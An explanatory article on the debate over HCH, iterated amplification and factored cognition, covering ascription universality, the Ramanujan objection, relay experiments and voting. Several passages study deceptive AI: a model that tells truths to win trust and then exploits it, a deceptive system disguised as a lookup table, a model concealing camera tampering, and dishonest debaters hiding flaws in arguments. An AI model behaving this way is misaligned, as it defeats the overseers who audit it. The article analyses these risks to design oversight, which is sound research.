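# HCH and factored cognition: the dispute over whether they could be capable and safe

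## What is HCH, and what would have to be true for it to work?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised model of a person answering a question with unlimited help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want) who later worked at OpenAI, published the idea in January 2016. Nobody can build HCH, because it would require an endless supply of identical humans, but it matters as a target for training AI. If engineers could train a system to give the answers HCH would give, that system might far outperform any single person while its answers still traced back to human judgement. Since 2018 researchers, most of them writing on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, have argued over whether HCH would be capable enough to be worth imitating,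 and whether anyone could safely act on its answers.

### Copies asking copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of the 2016 essay, Christiano (2018) imagines a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. Given any question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would say if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later one of the scheme's sharpest critics, suggested the recursive acronym.

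Each participant in the tree has a fairly ordinary task. Hugh receives a question and has a short time, say 15 minutes, to answer it. If he can't answer it alone, he writes a smaller question that would help, and a fresh copy of him gets that question, with 15 minutes and helpers of his own. The copy knows nothing about the original problem beyond what Hugh put into the sub-question. To Hugh, the reply seems to come back immediately, and he then either asks another question or writes his answer.

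Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test the idea with real people. (Christiano sat on its board when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him.) A compact definition comes from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Let H be a person with 15 minutes, and let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves a task x using at most n calls on such a person. With no helpers, f(x, n) is just H(x). With helpers it becomes

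f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

where the second term means that the person may call further instances of H, who may call others, so long as the whole tree stays within n calls. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

A finite budget, n, turns the ideal into something one could run. Each person receives a budget along with the question and decides how much of it each sub-question may use. Whatever a helper uses is subtracted from the asker's budget.

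The budget also removes an ambiguity in the original definition. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it pointed out that HCH is a fixed point, a behaviour that reproduces itself when you run it through its own definition, and that there may be many of these, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always answered a certain question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, any reply would satisfy the definition. A tree with a finite budget has a bottom level where somebody has to answer without help, so the answers above it are no longer arbitrary.

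### A sum worked by hand

Suppose Hugh, at the top, is asked how many ways there are to write 5 as a sum of at least two positive integers, if order does not matter. He sorts the possible sums by their largest number, which must be 4, 3, 2 or 1. For each case, he asks one copy of himself how many ways there are to make up the remainder using positive integers no larger than that largest number, counting a single number as a way.

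| Largest number | Question for the helper | Ways | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Make 1 from numbers no larger than 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Make 2 from numbers no larger than 3 | 2; 1+1 | 2 |
| 2 | Make 3 from numbers no larger than 2 | 2+1; 1+1+1 | 2 |
| 1 | Make 4 from numbers no larger than 1 | 1+1+1+1 | 1 |

Hugh adds 1, 2, 2 and 1 and replies "6". This took five calls to H. The helper who made 3 out of ones and twos was not told that the original problem was about 5, and didn't need to know. If his question had been too big for him, he could have split it again by the same rule.

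The only hard step in this example is splitting the question. If Hugh had forgotten to cap the remaining numbers, his helpers would have correctly returned 1, 2, 3 and 5. Hugh would then have reported 11, which is wrong, and none of the helpers could have noticed the mistake.

Ought used the same puzzle, with 100 in place of 5, as a sample problem in a relay experiment with volunteer programmers. The answer is 190,569,291, and a tree that splits all the way down to individual sums needs that many people in its bottom row. Most of their questions would be repeats, since there are only about 5,000 different ones. A tree that records past answers, as Ought suggests for practical versions, would need a tiny fraction of the labour.

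### Longer exchanges and bigger data

Hugh cannot paste a whole book into a plain sub-question. The remedy in Ought's taxonomy is a pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A helper can pass the pointer on unopened, or open it and look at a small part of the data. To summarise a book, Hugh might read the first few sentences himself and pass on a pointer to the rest. With pointers, the tree can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

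A second extension lets Hugh send a helper follow-up messages instead of starting afresh each time. Christiano calls this version strong HCH and the plain version weak HCH. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes strong HCH more loosely, as copies that talk to one another directly and share an external memory that all of them can read and write. Ought preferred data that nobody can alter once it exists, because this keeps each worker's instructions simple (return whatever most helps the person who asked) and because, with shared memory, an edit in one part of the tree can disrupt work in another.

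By Zhu's account, most readers take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano by 2018 meant the strong one, so people talk past each other. The distinction affects the arguments. Zhu concedes, for example, that weak HCH would struggle to design a rocket if the people in the tree knew no calculus. Strong HCH might manage by accumulating knowledge in the shared memory, with the humans working on it rather like ants in a colony, but then it is less clear that any of them would understand the rocket.

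### From the ideal to a training method

Christiano's plan for approximating HCH is iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person, H, answers questions with help from several copies of an AI model, X. Engineers train X to imitate the team's answers. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

At the start, X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers easy questions without help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X. X learns to answer these harder questions directly, and the process repeats with still harder ones.

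HCH is the ideal limit of this cycle, reached with perfect imitation and endless rounds. After one round, X imitates H alone. After two, it imitates H consulting copies of H. After n rounds, it imitates a tree n levels deep, although no round uses more than one person and a handful of assistants.

If each person asks two sub-questions and the splitting goes on for 100 levels, the bottom level has 2^100 people, or about 10^30. Much of the optimism of Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, comes from this figure. He thinks a tree of that size need not reason the way a person does, because it can use approaches much closer to brute force. Perfect imitation would reach that depth in roughly 100 rounds, and Shah thinks the plan stays reasonable even if imperfect imitation takes 100 times as many. But no model literally runs 10^30 people, so X can match the tree only where a method needing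 far less computation gives the same answers.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items is repeated many times. One can find where 20 shuffles take an item by asking where 10 take it, then where another 10 take it from there. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of worked examples.

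So the loop can be stable, at least on small problems. But a short hand-written program, not a human, split those problems into parts. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Everything else depends on whether humans can do this. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, assumes that a person given a piece of a task can identify the smaller parts that make it up, and that the person can do very small instances unaided. Somebody defending a computer network might divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact. Many levels down, somebody else has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

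Factored cognition is the general name for this approach, in which people solve a thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks that each person can do without knowing the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question from a branch of physics you have never heard of, and you have no hope of doing it alone. But suppose you can delegate to 100 copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes but works so fast that you see the results immediately. Then suppose each copy also has 100 assistants. The question is which problems, if any, you still couldn't solve.

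The factored cognition hypothesis is that factored cognition can handle essentially all the hard problems that matter with a tolerable amount of resources. A tree with pointers can run any program, but the hypothesis doesn't follow from this, because the people in the tree still have to come up with the program while working in 15-minute pieces.

It doesn't follow from the more modest assumption that training needs, either. Christiano and colleagues point out that the assistants only have to help *at all*. If ten copies of X working together do 10 per cent better than one, X can still learn from the team. They add that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and clashing interests, neither of which should be a problem among copies of a single model. This is a decent reason to expect the first rounds of training to work, but not much of a guide to where the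 gains run out. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (August 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth instead takes the record of human organisations as evidence that hard problems are mostly difficult to divide up.

### Capable and safe

HCH's capability and its safety are separate questions. The first is whether the tree could keep up with AI systems that developers train in other ways, for instance by rewarding whatever gets results. The second is whether its answers would remain honest and well meant when they are built from the work of 10^30 hurried people. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on Christiano's proposals for years, has pressed the second question hardest. He worries about human safety problems, meaning that people have failings much like those we fear in AI, such as bad judgement in unfamiliar situations.

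Christiano's plan leaves little room to trade capability for safety, because the tree also has to audit the models. As Zhu describes it, the person and their assistants train each new model to explain its actions, audit a few randomly chosen explanations in great depth, and severely punish any sign of subversion. This works only if the auditors can follow the model's reasoning. If the model has learned something that the people in the tree could not work out together, they cannot tell an honest explanation from a doctored one. Christiano's term for a tree that passes this test is ascription universality. A tree that is too weak is therefore also unsafe, even if the people in it mean well.

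Competition also links safety to capability. Zhu describes the aim as assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above human level. If the safe method produces a clearly weaker product, developers will have strong reasons to use another method, and the safe one won't help anyone if it isn't used.

The two goals also conflict, as Christiano acknowledged when he first proposed HCH. A guarded Hugh, who refuses to act on strange arguments or trust surprising replies, is more likely to get answers that reflect his interests but less likely to solve hard problems. Christiano did not claim to know whether a prudent person could achieve both goals.

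### What the human has to be like

Even people who broadly favor HCH disagree about what the person at each node must be like. On one view, that person must be aligned. You start with something weak that wants the right things and scale it up in a way that keeps it aligned. Each copy will act as a conscientious human assistant would, and hopefully so will the team.

Yudkowsky objects to that last step. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that an agent's alignment extends only to things the agent understands. His example is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. The room can order dinner, but the man can't make it order what he likes. Christiano answered that he was not arguing from aligned parts to an aligned whole.

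The rival view, which came up on LessWrong in discussion of Ought's relay experiment, is that the unit need only be cheap and honest. "Honest" here means that each person works only on the question in front of them, and that every message passes in plain English where the operator can read it. On this view, the system is like a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job. An outsider can learn what is going on by following the official paperwork, since nobody sets up a shadow organisation unless somebody asks for one.

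This standard is easier to meet, but meeting it achieves less. An honest tree does what you told it to do and isn't working against you, but you might still regret running it. This gap matters because, as others in the same discussion objected, most humans may not be aligned even with themselves. An ordinary person given enormous power might well ruin things by their own standards. Building the tree from copies of *you* helps a little, since you at least share your own goals. But the training data would have to come from a great many people, so each unit in the tree would be a model's blend of all of them.

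## Could HCH match a reasoner like Ramanujan?

An HCH tree can audit an AI model only if the tree knows whatever the model knows. In January 2019, Christiano tried to define this requirement in *Towards formalizing universality*. He called it "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to signal that he hoped for a better definition later. Within two months Alex Zhu, who had written the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, asked whether HCH could meet the standard if the reasoner it had to match was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who credited his gifts to his family goddess.

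### Knowing whatever another system knows

You find out what HCH believes by asking it and taking its answer at face value. An arbitrary computation, C, may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to it based on how it behaves. If a chess program seems to be trying to win, its moves might suggest that it rates a pawn as worth three turns. If a program outputs 1 for some number, but would have output 0 if the number were composite, you can say it knows that the number is prime.

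Different methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same program. Christiano doesn't choose between them, but requires HCH to do better than the beliefs that *any* reasonable method ascribes to C. He leaves "reasonable" vague, except that the method must not do the hard work itself, since the knowledge would then come from the method rather than from C.

The next step is to say what "better" means. More accurate about everything is too much to ask, because even a true piece of information will push some of your guesses the wrong way. (Learn that it rains most days in June and you will be further out about the one dry Tuesday.) Christiano asks instead whose beliefs an onlooker would go by. One set of beliefs, E1, dominates another, E2, if

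E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

Here X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as one that equals 1 if a bridge is still standing next year and 0 if it isn't. E1[X] is HCH's estimate of X, and E2[X] is the estimate ascribed to C. The plain E stands for the onlooker's expectations. Φ(E1, E2) is some information about what HCH and C believe, and the vertical bar means "given". So the left side is the onlooker's estimate of X given that information, and the right side is what the onlooker expects HCH's estimate to be, given the same information.

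Suppose the onlooker learns that HCH gives the bridge a 0.9 chance and C gives it 0.2. The right side of the equation is 0.9, so the left side must be too, which means the onlooker adopts HCH's estimate and gives C's no weight. The equation must hold for every X and every simply stated Φ, however much Φ reveals about C.

This condition is strong because it holds only if HCH has already absorbed everything useful in C. For example, if C designs a computer with a hidden back door that will work, HCH has to know about the back door. Otherwise, learning C's beliefs would change the onlooker's mind.

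Christiano would have preferred a definition without an onlooker, but that would require an account of justified belief, and he didn't think philosophers had produced one he could use. With an onlooker in the definition, HCH must know everything the onlooker knows. As a commenter pointed out, the equation therefore fails if X is a random number the onlooker has just thought up. The same condition applies to debate, a related scheme in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. The condition also causes problems for plans to limit what each human in the tree sees, because people with restricted inputs can't use everything they know.

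The guarantee is also only that *you* don't expect C to outwit HCH. Christiano was content with that. In his view, people work on AI safety because they have an argument that something will go wrong, so a technique that defeats the argument removes their reason for worrying, even if something else goes wrong later.

No tree of fixed size can dominate every computation, because there is always a bigger computation. Christiano therefore proposes that HCH with a budget of kN should dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N, where k is some fixed number. If k is 10, HCH needs ten times the budget to understand a computation as to run it, whatever the computation's size. He models this on the universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

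### Ramanujan's street

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Zhu imagines an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. His main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When a friend asked how he did it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

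Zhu grants that spelled-out reasoning can check Ramanujan's claims, since later mathematicians have confirmed most of them. But he sees no reason to think such reasoning could have produced them, and no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style. HCH seems unlikely to match Ramanujan if it has to reproduce the intuitions behind his results.

The street puzzle can be solved by a standard method. A commenter on the post showed that the condition reduces to x² = n(n+1)/2, where x is the house number and n is the number of houses. This can be rearranged as (2n+1)² − 8x² = 1, a Pell equation, which is usually solved with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. An experienced number theorist might well see all this within a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who spent years proving the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan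 had worked to get every one of them.

This makes Ramanujan more like other great mathematicians, but it does little to support HCH, which would still have to match them. The number theorist who spots a Pell equation in a minute has spent hundreds or thousands of hours on similar problems, while nobody in the tree has more than 15 minutes.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, makes this central to his argument in *Intuition*. He thinks nearly all thinking is hidden from the thinker, so intuition isn't a special way of thinking, and people just use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards. You can't observe how your brain predicts where a ball will land or gets 40 from 5 times 8. Harth calls such steps, which a person can use but not inspect, primitives. Ramanujan's were unusually powerful. HCH can divide up the work that happens between primitives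 but not the primitives themselves, so it must either teach people new ones, which often takes years of practice, or rely on the ones they have. Filling the tree with copies of an expert gives HCH better primitives to start with, but it still can't add many.

I think this is right about how people learn and less conclusive about what a tree can do.

A step that nobody can inspect may still have a slower substitute made of steps that anybody can follow, just as you can replace 5 times 8 with repeated addition. Whether HCH could use the substitute depends on how much slower it is and whether anybody in the tree would think of it.

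The sum-splitting puzzle, which Zhu didn't use, shows both problems, because Ramanujan worked on it. For 100, repeated splitting gives exactly 190,569,291. In 1918 G. H. Hardy and Ramanujan published an approximate formula for the number of ways to write n as a sum, this time counting n by itself as one way:

exp(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3)

For 100, the formula gives about 199.3 million, which is 4.6 per cent too high, and it takes one line on a calculator. For 1,000, the error falls to 1.4 per cent. The recursion gives no sign that π is involved. To find the formula, somebody in the tree would have to think of treating the counts as coefficients of a function of complex numbers and studying how that function behaves near the edge of the region where it is defined.

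Once somebody had suggested the formula, though, the tree would be very good at testing it. Hardy and Ramanujan tested theirs in roughly this way, using the exact partition counts up to 200 that Percy MacMahon had worked out by hand. For 200, the first eight terms of a refined version of their formula added up to within a hundredth of his 13-digit figure.

A recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also shows that finding a result can be vastly harder than checking it. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a non-zero constant, then it has an inverse that is also built from polynomials. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely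 quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. This doesn't show that HCH would have missed it, because nobody set an HCH tree to look for it and a tree isn't limited to brute force.

Some of Christiano's idealised versions of HCH avoid this gap by assuming unlimited compute for the search. In one of them, the tree scores every possible piece of advice, up to about the length of C's description, by how informative it would be. A perfect optimiser picks the highest-scoring advice, and the tree uses it to answer the question. The tree therefore only needs to recognise Hardy and Ramanujan's idea, not come up with it. In practice a trained model would have to do the searching, and Christiano thought that none of his practical versions was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

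### The price of understanding a prover

Wei Dai guessed, in the comments on Zhu's post, that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. He found this plausible but didn't see why it would take few resources. The prover's algorithms might be convoluted, and explaining them might require new theory, such as a good account of logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted).

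If so, no fixed k is large enough. For example, if the work of understanding a computation grows with the square of its size, a computation of size 1,000 takes 1,000 times as much work to understand as to run, and one of size 1,000,000 takes a million times as much. Dai concluded that iterated amplification as a whole seems unlikely to keep up with ordinary machine learning, because an overseer who understands everything in the model it is training is in effect programming the model by hand, one small adjustment at a time.

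Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement for cases where HCH is used to filter out dangerous computations: the tree would reject anything it can't understand within kN steps. This is much easier to achieve, but the filter would also reject a harmless reasoner like Ramanujan, and developers who wanted its theorems would use something else.

Christiano answered that HCH can rely on an intuition because it works, without understanding it. If the prover's announcements keep turning out to have proofs, that is evidence that the prover outputs true statements, and a person in the tree can answer the sub-question "how often has it been right so far?" HCH can then trust the prover even on statements that nobody can check, as long as "it outputs truths" was more likely to begin with than "it outputs truths only where somebody can check".

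Dai worried that the second hypothesis might still have a probability of almost half, which is far too high for a scheme that has to take the same risk many times. Christiano asked how Dai got that figure. He added that a prover that is merely wrong in the unchecked cases is probably not a catastrophe.

The dangerous case is a process that outputs true statements in order to earn trust and exploit it later. Its record would be perfect until it exploited that trust, so HCH couldn't detect the danger from the record. HCH would have to look inside the process, which again requires reverse-engineering, although in a milder form. HCH needs to know what facts the process knows, which may take much less work than understanding every part of it. In Christiano's example, linear regression probably knows nothing that you don't, even though running it is far easier than designing a linear model by hand.

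Christiano's reply works well for Ramanujan himself, who had no hidden agenda and whose theorems other mathematicians could check. It is weakest for a deceptive model, the case universality was meant to handle.

Christiano himself worried most about opaque computations that "just work". He imagined a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large matrix to maximize its log determinant, subject to various constraints, and reads the forecast from one corner. You can interpret the rest of the matrix as beliefs about hundreds of other things, and since the program's forecasts are good, those beliefs may be good too.

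To dominate this program, HCH has to work out what each row stands for and whether to believe it. A track record for the corner entry doesn't settle that. Christiano hoped that the right interpretation would stand out because it explains both why the constraints make sense and why the forecasts succeed. He called this discussion "pretty speculative", which seems fair.

In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a problem about which ascriptions count. He imagines replacing a deceptive AI system with a lookup table that lists the same outputs. The table does no thinking, so someone who looks only at its internal workings will find no hidden beliefs and may call it safe, even though it takes the same harmful actions. Something similar could happen when training condenses a powerful system into a simpler one. Christiano replied that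 the table is easy to dominate, and that HCH must dominate the process that produced it. This seems to fix the definition, but it gives engineers more to do, because they would need to inspect the whole training process as well as the finished model.

### Where the idea went

Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes ran into a version of the same difficulty in debate experiments with people arguing about physics questions. They had hoped that debaters could establish a conclusion resting on an astronomically large argument by exploring only a few well-chosen branches of it. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a large argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem (Barnes and Christiano, 2020, *Debate update*).

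Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be composite but very hard to factor. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that this number has factors picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number. If the debate turns to either claim, the dishonest debater can split it in the same way. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, because honest arguments can also have a long series of steps and fail if any one step is wrong.

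They concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic", and that the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate. Their diagnosis also supports Zhu. Experts are often rightly confident of claims that they could never justify to a layperson step by step, because their confidence rests on concepts and experience that the layperson doesn't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues similarly that even when an AI model's computation is short, the version that a human could judge may be too long for the model to write out.

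In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial answer called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability and doesn't have to say where the flaw is. The prover must then pick a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover who has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is can't do this reliably, so obfuscation is no longer a winning strategy. However, honest arguments have to be stable, meaning that their conclusions mustn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps. A true claim that a human can reach only by a long and fragile chain of reasoning may still lose, and some of Ramanujan's leaps might be such claims.

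When Christiano published the definition of universality, he already seriously doubted that amplification alone would be enough. In the comments on *My research methodology* (2021), Rohin Shah recalled that people had been raising "brilliant flashes of insight" as a hard case for years, and asked what had finally changed Christiano's mind. Christiano said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes, but that by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients.

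In 2021 he described the main obstacle as what a model learns from a huge body of data. The intermediate results that would justify its conclusions are too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to rederive for each question, so no assistant can give them to the tree in pieces. He still didn't think anyone had written up a clean argument that the approach must fail.

His next idea, imitative generalisation, was to search from the start for models of the world that humans can understand with help, rather than trying to interpret an unfamiliar one afterwards. He soon found a plausible way for that to fail too. The question behind universality remained. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what security cameras will show. A plan might involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen,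 and the model would contain information about the tampering even though its predicted video looked perfect. The problem is to get the model to report that information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. HCH faced the same task with the unlabelled rows of the stock-market matrix.

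## Do many small pieces of human work add up to a solution?

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky thought that a tree of short-lived helpers, however many there were, could never invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe the curvature of the error, without writing out the full table of them. He imagined the helpers as copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stops existing at the end of that day.

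Yudkowsky chose this example because it is hard to explain. You can tell a beginner that a second derivative is like acceleration, but he knew of no picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. No helper in the tree lives long enough to learn calculus. He thought the helpers could succeed only by blindly carrying out the steps of a program that contained the understanding they lacked, like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He expected much better of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but the training scheme needs many recorded examples of a person at work, and nobody can collect enough month-long examples.

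Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He expected that people thinking only in short stretches would still eventually converge on good enough answers. He said the dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions, then running the experiment.

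### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought had people write programs in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved with code. Each problem would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. The first player had ten minutes with the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Then the next player, who had not yet seen any of the earlier work, took over. A relay ended when somebody computed an answer that the website accepted.

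A group of 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain, of 41 people, tried to count numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit as used. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of work, and Ought thinks it probably contributed to the chain's failure. On another problem, the players came within 0.00000001 of the right answer, but the problem still counts as unsolved.

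One player recalled opening ten-page documents that gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when somebody had left a self-contained job. On a problem about primes, for example, somebody had written that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and the player could write that without understanding the rest. Wentworth heard a harsher account from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

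Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient working in relay than working alone. It hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and players might have developed better strategies with practice. The relays were also short. There were 288 turns in the 48 hours, or about seven per problem, so the average problem got 72 minutes in total, and some would have taken one person longer than that. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

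A relay also differs from a tree in that each player has to absorb all the earlier work before adding to it. A helper in HCH sees only the one question they are given, which reduces the reading but leaves more work to whoever writes the questions. For example, "Does this line mark the first digit as used?" is easy to answer in ten minutes, but someone has to think of asking it. In 2019 Ought moved on to tree-shaped experiments, using software called Mosaic that showed each participant only their own sub-question.

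### Errors and votes

If a solution needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and each step is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

The obvious remedy is to give each step to three people and take the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. This triples the labour but raises the chance of completing all 100 steps to about 97 per cent.

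But this assumes the three people make mistakes independently, and HCH consists of copies of one person. If Hugh misunderstands negative numbers, so do all his copies. Suppose half of his errors are of this kind, so that all the copies fail on the same one step in 200. Voting then raises the chance of success from 37 per cent to only about 60 per cent, and adding more voters barely helps.

Voting among language models has the same weakness in principle, since the votes usually come from a single model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh instance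 of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

For each move, they kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

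1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing a million steps with no errors. A lead of four gives about 99 per cent. Each extra vote makes a wrong result roughly 100 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model was actually wrong about one time in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough, and the full run had no errors. The best models of the time, working alone, rarely got beyond six disks, which take 63 moves.

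The errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. They also discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted, because a rambling answer usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. When they repaired the formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps.

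This is good evidence that small steps can add up if somebody already knows the steps. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If most copies of Hugh would split a problem badly, polling more copies makes a bad split more certain. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems are ones that nobody can split this finely, or for which finding the split would take too much computation.

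Carrying out the steps used to be an obstacle too. EleutherAI, a research collective, had the much older GPT-3 do nested arithmetic one step at a time, and the model's accuracy fell from 66 per cent at one level of nesting to 17 per cent at three.

### Are companies a fair comparison?

Wentworth thought the relay result was predictable to anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people. He describes his 2022 post as an uncharitable rant that gives his underlying intuitions, not his considered opinion. It mainly argues that real bureaucracies are bad at thinking, even though most people in them are decent and honestly trying to help. Good coordinators and good ways of dividing work between people are both scarce.

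One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would get a better contract. He had seen the same with product designers and programmers. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this kind of problem, and he doesn't think anybody has found a general solution.

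Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as it does on an assembly line. But a plan for aligning AI by splitting problems has to work for every sub-problem that comes up, and a single one that people can't split without missing something crucial could ruin the plan.

Wei Dai thought that Wentworth was too quick to apply this to HCH. Like Christiano and colleagues, he thought that copies would avoid the conflicting interests that hold companies back. HCH can also keep adding coordinators, while companies have to economise on staff. Dai pointed out that in economists' models of the firm, most inefficiency comes from conflicting interests. Without those conflicts, the models can't explain why large hierarchical firms exist instead of everyone working as an independent contractor.

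Wentworth had read the same literature and came away with a different lesson. Working out who contributed what to a result is hard even among allies, because the information is hard to get. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. (He also expected memetic selection, the spread of messages that people like to pass on whether or not they are true.)

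Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do, until they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. They already trusted one another to report honestly. The price helped because each of them could see from it how much of a burden an outing would put on the others.

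Dai replied that needing a lot of detailed work needn't be a problem for HCH, which in theory has an infinite supply of free labour. He remained sceptical of HCH overall, but didn't think Wentworth had explained why shared values and free labour wouldn't be enough. His objection seems fair for the ideal version of HCH. In a tree with a limited budget of calls, though, labour isn't free, because each call used for coordination leaves one fewer for the problem.

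Rohin Shah had other reasons to distrust the comparison. A company has to train each employee in its procedures, but if every worker is a copy of one model, you can work out an elaborate protocol once and use it everywhere. The tree is also much bigger than any company. The relay hadn't surprised him, because before anyone played, he had guessed that relaying one of the harder problems would take over 1,500 people and be more than 50 times slower than solving it alone. He thought an easier problem might well end with the fifth player ignoring the notes and working out the answer.

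Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, and said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it. He didn't accept the point about size, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. He expected a team of copies of himself, with time to practise a protocol, to do far better than he could alone. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would also do much better than he could alone, but mainly because they wouldn't use very many copies.

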